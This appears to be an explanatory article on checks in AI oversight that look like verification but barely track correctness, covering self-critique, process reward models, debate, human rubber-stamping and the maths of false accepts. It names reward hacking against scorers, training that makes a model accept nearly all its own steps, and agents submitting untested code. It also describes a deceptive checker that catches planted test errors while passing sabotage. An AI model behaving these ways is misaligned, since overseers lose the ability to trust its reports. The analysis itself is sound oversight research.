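# Checks that only look like checking in AI oversight

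## What a check is and where AI oversight relies on one

Oversight of AI systems consists largely of checks. A check is any step in which a model or a person examines a piece of work and gives a verdict on it. Language models review their own answers, other models score those answers, several models debate them, and people approve the result. Any of these steps can look like checking, with a recalculation, a score or a signature, and still produce the same verdict whether the work is right or wrong. Such a step is called a performative check, though the term doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

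A program can check some work by running the code or comparing a number with a known answer. Outside code and mathematics, such checks cover little of the work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt to build them for every task where the data allowed one. Even after a second round of work on law and journalism, the checks applied to less than a quarter of items, because, for example, most press releases state no figure that a company filing could confirm. Models and people have to check the rest.

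### Four approvals of one wrong answer

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a probability problem that shows how an error gets through. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag into Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents?

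A version of GPT-4 answered with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 ways for the process to go. It then reasoned that five colours give five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, and concluded that the probability is 5/30, or 1/6. The count of five sounds plausible, and the arithmetic before and after it is correct, but after Alice's move Bob holds two balls of the colour she sent and can return either one. There are therefore ten favourable outcomes, and the answer is 1/3.

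In this example, a self-critique, a reward model, a debate and a human approver all approve the solution. Only the reward model's approval really happened. The other three are hypothetical examples of how such approvals can come about.

In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer also reviews it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts, which ask for an answer, a review of that answer, and a new answer in light of the review. On the ball problem, the review might recompute 5 × 6 and reduce 5/30, confirming the 30 and the 1/6. Those steps are correct, but they don't check the sentence about five ways. Sometimes the review itself is wrong. Another problem in the appendix by Lightman and colleagues asks for an odd number t such that t and t + 2 multiply to 1 modulo 23. The model proposed t = 1, wrote that it would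 plug the value in, and then wrote that 1(1 + 2) ≡ 1 (mod 23), "which is true". This is false because the product is 3.

Models also review their own work within a single chain of thought. Reflection is the part of the chain that re-examines an answer the model has already reached. It is confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, not only its final answer. To build one, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and then trained a model on about 800,000 of these labels to predict them. For a solution of n steps the PRM estimates the probability pᵢ that step i is correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product

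p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

so that one step with a low probability is enough to sink it. On the ball problem no step did. The researchers list the solution among the PRM's false positives. Some PRMs output only scores, while the kind that *VeriGate* (2026) groups as generative write out an assessment. That brings them close to a model judge, which is a language model with an instruction to grade or approve the work of a model.

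PRMs are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. It would have rejected 1/6, but only because someone already knew the answer was 1/3, and it gives full credit to a right answer that rests on wrong steps. A PRM can reward the steps themselves, but this introduces a new weakness because the PRM is itself a learned model that makes errors. VeriGate notes that models trained directly on PRM scores can exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

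Debate is a procedure in which models argue over an answer, either before a judge or until they agree or vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which several copies of a model answer separately, and then each copy reads the others' answers and updates its own. Suppose two copies answer 1/6 and one answers 1/3. In the next round, the dissenting copy writes that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees with 1/6, which makes the final answer unanimous. Yet neither of the other copies had mentioned Bob's second ball, a detail in the problem. This is an empty concession, a change of position that no argument or new information in the debate accounts for.

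Finally, a person receives the solution with its self-review, high step scores and unanimous debate result. People tend to accept a machine's output and look less hard for errors in it, which is called automation bias. This reviewer reads the last line and approves. Rubber-stamping is approval by a human reviewer who has not examined the item enough to find a flaw. The earlier approvals probably make rubber-stamping more likely, because each one produced a document that makes another check seem unnecessary.

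### Weak checks, clean work and deception

None of this yet proves that any of the four checks is performative. Good checks miss errors too. What matters is how the verdict varies with the work over many items, and three rates describe that. The catch rate is the share of flawed items that a check rejects. The false-accept rate is the share of flawed items that it passes, or one minus the catch rate. The false-reject rate is the share of sound items that it rejects. A check is performative when its catch rate and its false-reject rate are nearly equal, because it then turns away flawed and sound work about equally often. (How much a single pass is worth as evidence depends also on how common flaws are.)

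A high catch rate alone does not show that a check works, since a program that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of automatically written checking programs, includes one such program for a banking task. The program's list of allowed tools left out a permitted, read-only lookup, and it rejected all nine valid solutions it received.

The PRM that passed the ball solution is a weak check, but still a check, because its scores depend partly on whether a solution is correct. When Lightman and colleagues had it pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, its pick was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote.

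A check may also find nothing because nothing is wrong. Published news articles have already passed an editor, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* points out, so a further check would find almost no differences to explain. In a log of approvals, a careful reviewer of excellent work looks the same as someone who rubber-stamps mixed work. Planted errors, which are put into the work on purpose, can distinguish the two because they make it possible to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Lightman and colleagues did something close to this with their labellers. Candidates had to label 30 solutions in which the researchers had already identified the errors, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time got the work. The researchers then mixed further control items into the job to see whose quality was slipping.

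Deliberate deception differs from performative checking because it requires an aim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that sabotages research inside an AI company, for example by producing false results. No such aim is needed to explain the ball problem, where one model miscounted and another missed the error. The two problems overlap in practice, because a performative check would let sabotage through as easily as an honest mistake, but they need different tests. A deceptive checker could catch every planted error it recognised as a test and still let through the flaws that served its aim, so a good catch rate would not expose it.

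### Uninformative and idle checks

A check can be empty in two ways. It is uninformative, and therefore performative, if its verdict does not track correctness. It is idle if its verdict changes nothing that follows. A reviewer who spots Bob's second ball but records the objection in a field that nobody reads has carried out an informative but idle check. A self-critique that leads a model to abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones is uninformative but not idle. One can test whether a check is uninformative by changing the work and seeing how the verdict responds, and whether it is idle by changing the verdict and seeing what happens next.

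*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for what counts as verification by agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. An agent has verified its work only if, once a candidate solution exists, it actively obtains external evidence about at least one of the final requirements. Running a test or opening the output file counts, but writing that the result "looks correct" does not.

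An agent can meet that standard and still learn almost nothing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote finite element solvers, programs that approximate physical behaviour by dividing an object into small pieces. In one case the solver passed the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. A frequent fault was that the tests confirmed general properties that a wrong solver can also have. In another case the agent revised its tests but not the solver, which passed the revised tests and failed three of five benchmark checks. In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent changed its code after testing and submitted the new version unchecked. These cases fit neither category neatly, because the tests, though possibly informative, were of the old code.

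### Where these ideas come from

The suspicion that checking can become a ceremony predates language models. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described the rapid growth of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits joined financial ones. According to Bruen's summary in *The System Cannot Fail* (2010), Power argued that audit routines can end up serving only to keep the audit system credible, without the learning and improvement that are supposed to justify them. Power did not reject auditing, and Bruen thought the book sometimes lacked empirical support.

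In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power took up three criticisms: that the thesis leaned too heavily on the United Kingdom, that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and that it lacked a mechanism to explain why audit persists and changes. The sampling objection applies fully to AI. Collecting only cases in which an approval turned out to be empty shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The ball problem is one such case. On mechanism, researchers who study AI have an advantage over those who study audit, because they can rerun the same checker on altered work as often as they like.

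The early AI results come from systems that have long been surpassed, but researchers still use the terms they set. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making statements to persuade a human judge, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If an agent hides a flaw, its opponent gains by pointing it out, and the judge has to assess only that point.

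In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take). By judging answers directly, the same judge could settle only problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a quickly checkable proof. Irving and colleagues stressed that this was an analogy and that whether the claim holds for human judges was an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. Seven years later, Buhl still listed research problems to solve before debate could support a compelling argument that a system is safe.

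Under the 2018 debate rules, an agent that switches arguments admits defeat and loses. The 2023 version by Du and colleagues reversed that incentive by instructing each copy of the model to update its answer in light of the others. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 77% to 85%. But they found the models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the full set of 1,319 test problems. Debate with nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

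Process supervision gives feedback on steps and not only on results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of it with outcome-based feedback. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but among solutions with a right final answer, at least 12.4% contained a wrong step when reinforcement learning had rewarded only final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used far more labels and harder problems, and found that process supervision produced better final answers as well. That advantage may not be fundamental, because Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to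 factors polynomial in the number of steps. They attributed any observed gap to the algorithms.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested self-critique by asking GPT-4 to review its own answers to a sample of grade-school problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, about as often as a perfect reviewer would have, since 75.9% of its first answers were right. But its changes more often turned right answers wrong than wrong answers right. When the researchers used the known solutions to stop the review whenever an answer was already correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%, so it could fix some wrong answers but could not identify them on its own.

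Some later models show a similar pattern on at least one narrow task. In *What to Format and How* (2026), models including GPT-5 re-evaluated documents they had formatted themselves. The results stayed flat or got slightly worse, as the models reported violations in correctly formatted text. Two of the four models made modest gains, but these came entirely from re-running failed tool calls.

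## When passing a check is evidence: the theory

How much a pass should raise confidence in a piece of work depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the work that is sound before anyone checks it, s the share of sound work that the check passes (one minus the false-reject rate) and a the false-accept rate. Then a share p·s of all the work is sound and passes, while a share (1 − p)·a is flawed and passes anyway. The chance that an item is sound, given that it passed, is

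p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a)

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are sound and that a check passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 are sound and pass. If the check also passes 70% of the flawed answers, 210 of those get through, and the probability that a passed answer is sound is 665/875, or 0.76. That is only slightly higher than the 0.70 expected without a check. If a second check passes the same share of sound answers but only 10% of the flawed ones, 30 flawed answers get through and the probability rises to 0.96. Testing the two checks only on sound answers would not reveal this difference, because both pass 95% of them.

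The formula is simpler in odds form, where a pass multiplies the odds that the work is sound by s/a. That factor is about 1.4 for the first check and about 9.5 for the second. A fully performative check has s = a, so the factor is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

The weak check's rejections are still informative, even though its passes provide almost no evidence. It rejects 125 of the 1,000 answers, and 90 of those are flawed. Weak checks probably keep a good reputation partly because their users regularly see them catch real errors.

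### Severity

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2024) defends a similar principle, that there is evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". Mayo calls this probability the severity of the test. For a check on AI work, the nearest equivalent is the catch rate, 1 − a. Mayo and Spanos (2006) discuss the corresponding mistake in statistics, the fallacy of acceptance. A researcher commits it by treating the lack of a significant effect as evidence that there is no effect, without asking whether the test could have found one. Readers can make the same mistake with a report of "no issues found".

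Severity differs from the probability in the formula. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from highly probable ones, and a claim can be either one without the other. If 99% of the work is sound, an item that a rubber stamp has passed is sound with probability 0.99, though nobody has tested it. If only 10% of the work is sound, an item that passes the better check above (s = 0.95, a = 0.1) has passed a fairly severe test but is still about as likely to be flawed as sound. Someone deciding whether to use one answer needs the probability. Whether the check is worth keeping depends on its severity, because a high probability may be due entirely to the quality of the work.

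*The Certainty Bound* (2026) connects the two by asking whether a test's error rates can deliver a stated level of reliability, given how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. It presents this as an interpretive link to Mayo's account, not an equivalence, partly because severity in Mayo's full sense concerns a specific error, which a single overall number cannot capture. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises the related objection that severity requires the probability of a result if the hypothesis were false, and there is no general method for calculating that probability because a hypothesis can be false in many ways.

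AI checks have the same problem. A check might catch 95% of arithmetic slips but only 5% of overlooked cases. If the two kinds of flaw are equally common, its false-accept rate is 0.5, and a pass raises the probability that the work is correct from 0.70 to 0.82. If all the flaws are overlooked cases, the false-accept rate is 0.95, and a pass barely raises the probability. The self-review in the ball problem had the same weakness. A catch rate therefore means little without a description of the errors it was measured on.

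### Picking the best of many samples

Weak checks also limit what a system can gain by trying repeatedly. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N solutions to one problem and the system submits one that passed the check. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proved that false accepts cap the accuracy of this procedure.

The proof is short. Let the N solutions be independent, each sound with probability p, and let the check pass every sound one. A single solution passes with probability q = p + (1 − p)·a. If none of them passes, all are flawed, because this check never rejects sound work, and whatever the system submits is wrong. If at least one passes, the system submits one of those. A pass/fail verdict gives it no way to rank them, so its choice is sound with probability p/q. Hence

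accuracy = (1 − (1 − q)^N) · p/q

The first factor is less than 1 for every N, so accuracy is always below p/q = p / (p + (1 − p)·a). With p = 0.2, this upper bound is about 0.26 when a = 0.7 and about 0.71 when a = 0.1.

| Solutions drawn | Chance that at least one is sound | Accuracy with a = 0.1 | Accuracy with a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

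The ceiling is the earlier formula with s = 1. More samples make it more likely that at least one solution is sound, but the check cannot separate it from the flawed ones that also passed. A value of 0.7 is plausible, since one of the PRMs that Agrawal and colleagues list passed 69% of wrong steps.

False rejections have a milder effect. If the check never passes flawed work (a = 0), anything that passes is sound, and the system only has to keep drawing solutions until one passes. With p = 0.2, a perfect check needs 11 solutions for a 90% chance of finding a sound one, and a check that rejects half of the sound solutions needs 22. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections merely delay convergence, but that strictly holds only when a = 0. Otherwise, their expression for precision implies a ceiling of p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a), which falls as s falls. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.1, rejecting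 half of the sound solutions lowers the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.56.

Slowing the search also hurts a system that gets only one try. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. When the agents had one attempt per issue, filtering their patches through a model judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agents could not try again.

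Experiments with older models show the levelling off. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving before 100 samples. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43%, while the chance that at least one sample was right reached 98%.

The simple formula is too optimistic here because it gives every problem the same p. Suppose instead that half of the problems have p = 0.4 and the model never solves the other half. The average p is still 0.2, but with a = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.87 on the first half and zero on the second, which averages to 0.43 instead of 0.71. Real solve rates are uneven in a similar way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 mathematics problems that Iyengar examined.

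So a pass that comes only after many failures deserves suspicion. The share of passes that are false is (1 − p)·a divided by the overall pass rate, and it grows as passes become rarer. With a = 0.01 and no false rejections, about 9% of passes are false when one attempt in ten passes, and about half are false when one in fifty does. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relation and tests it by having human experts re-mark answers that had passed. The false share rose with the number of attempts the model had needed, and model judges given the same task underestimated that share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also weighs the harm of returning a wrong solution against the benefit of returning a right one. When the harm was ten times the benefit, the best number of samples was zero for almost every model it covered.

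The theorem covers pass/fail verdicts, but some systems instead submit the solution with the highest score. Their accuracy depends on how reliable the check is at the top of its range, which may be better or worse than its average reliability. In Iyengar's data, a combined score from many judges and reward models picked the right answer 86–93% of the time on one mathematics benchmark, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, the same score was right about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

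### Shared blind spots

Adding a second check can make up for a weak one, but how much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors jointly miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same errors, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. With four such reviewers, the figures are 0.16% and 20%.

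Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. For two checkers with false-accept rates a₁ and a₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share of flawed items that both accept is

a₁·a₂ + ρ·√(a₁(1 − a₁))·√(a₂(1 − a₂))

For the two reviewers, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. This rate can never exceed the error rate of the better checker. Gorbett and colleagues then measured the terms on 15 open-weight models that judged the same claims from five datasets. The average correlation between two models' yes-or-no answers was 0.25. At that correlation, the two reviewers would both miss 8%, twice the rate expected if they were independent. The models answered without any reasoning, so the figure may not apply to judges that work through a problem first.

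People often try to get independence by choosing a checker from another model family. In one version of the experiment, where simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal activations, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. Lowering the correlation had little effect because about half of the joint misses came from the formula's a₁·a₂ term, which depends only on accuracy. It is therefore generally better to choose a more accurate checker than a less similar one.

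Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of claims, exactly one of which had to be true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and its acceptance doesn't depend on which is true. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Without any labels, these contradictions were enough to show that at least 2–11% were false. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels these look the same as agreement on the truth.

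Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability rose. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that they made errors in the same places. The data could not separate the possible causes, which include overly literal reading, shared habits from training and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

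More votes can make a check slightly worse. Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges already believe, and Iyengar proved that it lowers the best-of-N ceiling exactly when it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than correct ones. On the mathematics benchmark, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so s/a fell slightly and the extra calls didn't help. On the science questions, where disagreement among judges was more useful, the acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and the nine calls raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. In debate, the judgments are even less independent, because the debaters read each other's answers first. Theorists have modelled a debater's belief as a martingale,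 a quantity whose expected next value is its present one.

### When self-checking helps

A model can benefit from checking its own steps, even though this would seem to be the worst case of a shared blind spot. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, and also proved that the check needn't be strong.

In their simplified setting, a problem takes n steps. As long as the work so far is right, the model proposes a correct next step with probability p. It then judges the step, accepting a correct one with probability s and a wrong one with probability a. If it rejects the step, it tries again from the same place, and if it accepts a wrong step, the answer will be wrong. On each try, the model therefore proposes and accepts a correct step with probability p·s and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)·a. With unlimited retries,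 the step it finally accepts is correct with probability p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a), the same formula as before. The whole solution is correct with that probability raised to the power n, compared with p^n without checking.

Checking therefore helps when s > a. Yu and colleagues write the condition as a limit on errors: self-checking does no harm if and only if the false-reject and false-accept rates add up to at most 1, and it makes no difference when they add up to exactly 1. At that point the catch rate equals the false-reject rate, so in this model a check is performative exactly when it leaves accuracy unchanged. Small advantages add up over many steps. With p = 0.8, a false-reject rate of 0.3 and a false-accept rate of 0.2, a ten-step solution is right 50% of the time with checks and 11% without. With checks, it takes about 17 attempted steps on average.

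To test this, they trained very small models, of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles without using natural language. A program labelled sample steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict the labels. These are the results for multiplications in which the longer number had six to eight digits, with one verdict per step:

| Model size | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks |
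|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| 4 million | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 16 million | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% |

The two larger models behaved as predicted. The smallest lost eight points even though its error rates add up to only 0.41. The theorem assumes unlimited retries, each as good as the first attempt, and neither assumption held here. The models had a budget of 64 steps, after which they carried on without checks. On multiplication, they also took their most probable step at the first attempt but sampled at random on retries, so a false rejection replaced a good step with a less reliable one. Yu and colleagues also analyse retries that get worse, and their condition for guaranteeing a benefit in that case is much stricter.

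They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The 4-million model's accuracy with checks rose from 62.2% to 77.0%, but its false-accept rate rose from 2.4% to 55.5% while its false-reject rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. Most of the improvement came from better first attempts, and the benefit of checking shrank from 5.3 points to 3.4. They explain that false rejections use up a limited budget, so accepting nearly everything earns more reward than judging well. In another experiment, they fixed the error rates and let the model choose whether to check. When 10% of correct steps were rejected, it learned to check 59.8% of its steps. At 40% it stopped checking, though by the theorem, checking would still have helped if retries were unlimited.

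### When reading is worth the reviewer's time

Human reviewers also have to decide whether a check is worth the effort. Suppose reading an item takes effort c and missing a flaw causes the reviewer a loss L, measured in the same units. If a share f of the items is flawed and reading finds every flaw, skipping an item causes an average loss of f·L, so reading is worthwhile only when f is greater than c/L.

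With c = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2%. A reviewer who faces flaws in 0.5% of items expects to lose 0.25 per item by skipping and 1 by reading, so they skip. Planting errors in a further 3% of items raises the flaw rate to 3.5% and the expected loss from skipping to 1.75, so reading becomes the better choice. This works only if the reviewer can't recognise the planted items and loses as much by missing one as by missing a real flaw. If they lost only 10 by missing a planted error, the expected loss from skipping would be 0.55 and they would still skip. Planting errors in 3% of items is also not enough if careful reading finds only half of the flaws, because the threshold then doubles to 4%.

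In this model, improving the AI system can lead to slightly more flawed items going out, because the reviewer stops reading. Suppose that 4% of items are flawed and that reading finds 90% of flaws. When the reviewer reads every item, 0.4% go out with a flaw. If the system improves until only 0.5% of its items are flawed and the reviewer then stops reading, 0.5% go out with a flaw, though the reviewer saves the time spent reading.

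Earlier checks can have the same effect by changing what the reviewer believes. For example, a piece of work might start with a 70% chance of being sound and then pass two checks, each with s = 0.95 and a = 0.1. If the checks are independent, the remaining chance of a flaw is about 0.5%, and skipping is reasonable. If they always give the same verdict, the second adds no information and the chance is 4.3%, more than twice the threshold. A reviewer who assumes the checks are independent skips in both cases.

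L is also the reviewer's own loss from a missed flaw, which may be far smaller than the harm to the organisation. If each flaw costs the organisation 5,000 and 0.5% of items are flawed, each unread item costs it 25 on average, far more than reading the item would. Reviewers would have more reason to read if they were blamed more for missed flaws or if each item took less work.

Real reviewers don't know f and rarely calculate. They infer it from a run of clean items, get tired, and read with varying attention rather than either reading an item or not. Because of automation bias, they may also miss flaws in items they do read. The model gives a reason even a diligent person would stop looking, but only experiments can establish how people respond to planted errors.

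### Error rates that move

These formulas all treat p, s and a as fixed, but in practice they vary with the work being checked. Judges may be more or less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones, and averaging over both misleads. When Iyengar used average error rates to predict how much nine judge calls would add on the science questions, the predicted gain was 10.0 points and the actual gain was 4.8. A forecast that used each question's own error rates was within 0.2 points of the actual gain.

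The false-accept rate also depends on which model produced the work. On a set of short programming tasks, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, whose mistakes were harder to expose. With reward models, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the pass mark for each model, but a fixed set of tests has no pass mark to reset. A false-accept rate measured on last year's model may therefore be badly out of date.

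Training against a check changes the rates further, because the model adapts its work to the check. Agrawal and colleagues note that in a standard form of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the best policy multiplies the original probability of a step by exp(r/β), where r is the step's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, this multiplier is about 150 times larger for a wrong step if a PRM scores it at 0.9 instead of 0.4. Errors that the check overrates become more common, so the false-accept rate measured before training understates the rate afterwards.

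## Counting what reasoning models' self-checks change

Applying these formulas to a real check requires measuring its error rates. This seems easy with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their transcripts contain many phrases such as "let me double-check", so researchers can count how often the answer changes afterwards.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted what self-checks changed in eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 transcripts on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the AMC competition, Olympiad Bench and the easier MATH500. Another language model listed every line in each transcript that stated an answer to the problem or was one trivial step from one. A program then compared these candidate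 answers with the known solution.

Everything after the first candidate answer counted as reflection, and each move from one candidate to the next counted as one reflection. Some reflections were neither confirmatory nor corrective, because they replaced a right answer with a wrong one or one wrong answer with another. Four people reviewed 426 extracted candidates from 100 transcripts and accepted 94% of them. They saw only lines the extractor picked out, so their review does not measure how many candidates the extractor missed.

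Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (the word fragments models write in), depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted single steps, including steps that come before any answer. GPT-5 labelled the reflective steps of four models. A step was a "recheck" if it tested an earlier result and a "rethink" if it changed the approach. About 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. A human expert also labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones.

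A recheck counted as corrective only if the earlier result was wrong, the recheck exposed the error, and a correct result replaced the wrong one without introducing a new error. A recheck that reaffirmed a wrong result therefore went into the same category as one that reaffirmed a right result.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule. The researchers used one prompt to have a model label whether a step was a reflection, and a second to have it label whether the reflection affirmed what came before. On 20 problems they had labelled by hand, the model was right 80.6% of the time. It had the most trouble with reflections that only repeated an earlier conclusion.

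### From confirmations to a catch rate

None of these percentages is a catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a check repairs. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It then checks every answer once, repairs 20 of the 200 wrong ones and spoils 2 of the right ones. The other 978 answers stay the same, so about 98% of the checks are confirmatory. But a perfect check would also confirm 98% of answers if 98% of them were right to begin with. The share of confirmations depends heavily on how good the first answers are. The model's check has a catch rate of only 10% (20 of 200), while the perfect check has a catch rate of 100%.

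The first check has a catch rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 0.25%, which makes it weak but not quite performative. Of the 22 answers it changed, 20 had been wrong. But its confirmation adds very little evidence that an answer is right, since 798 of the 978 confirmed answers (81.6%) were right, compared with 80% of all answers before the check.

Kang and colleagues published the accuracy of first and final answers, which allows a rough version of this calculation. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the net share of wrong answers repaired, counting each spoiled right answer against the repairs. On average across all models and benchmarks, 76.8% of first answers and 79.4% of final answers were right, so reflection repaired a net 11% of wrong first answers. The figure ranges from 7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 19% for Qwen3-8B. The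 true catch rate may be higher, since a model can reject a wrong answer but replace it with another wrong one.

The differences between benchmarks are larger:

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
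| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Counting how many reflections confirm an earlier answer hides how many wrong first answers a model repaired on MATH500. Magistral-Small gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per transcript on that benchmark. Each answer after the first counts as a reflection, so 100 transcripts contain about 830 reflections. Accuracy rose from 94% for first answers to 97% for final answers, which takes as few as three corrective reflections per 100 transcripts. So perhaps only 0.4% of the reflections were corrective, but they repaired half of the wrong first answers.

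The MATH500 figure is probably too high. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to extract and mark. Many answers in MATH500 and Olympiad Bench are expressions, and a first attempt can count as wrong because it is incomplete or badly formatted. An extractor that makes mistakes on 6% of candidates could also account for some of the 9% of first answers marked wrong on MATH500. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found results that fit this explanation. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its finished answers, it corrected only five wrong ones, all by changing the formatting. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. The AIME figures of 2% and 5% are therefore a safer guide to how often reflection corrects a real reasoning mistake.

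The step counts don't allow the same calculation, because they don't show how many of the results under check were wrong.

### Counts on 2026 models

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, report the needed rates directly, and for much newer models. They gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters encode a word or phrase, and compared the first and final answers in each visible chain of thought. The models repaired between 3.1% and 22.8% of their wrong first answers. Seven of the eleven show the range:

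| Model | First answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
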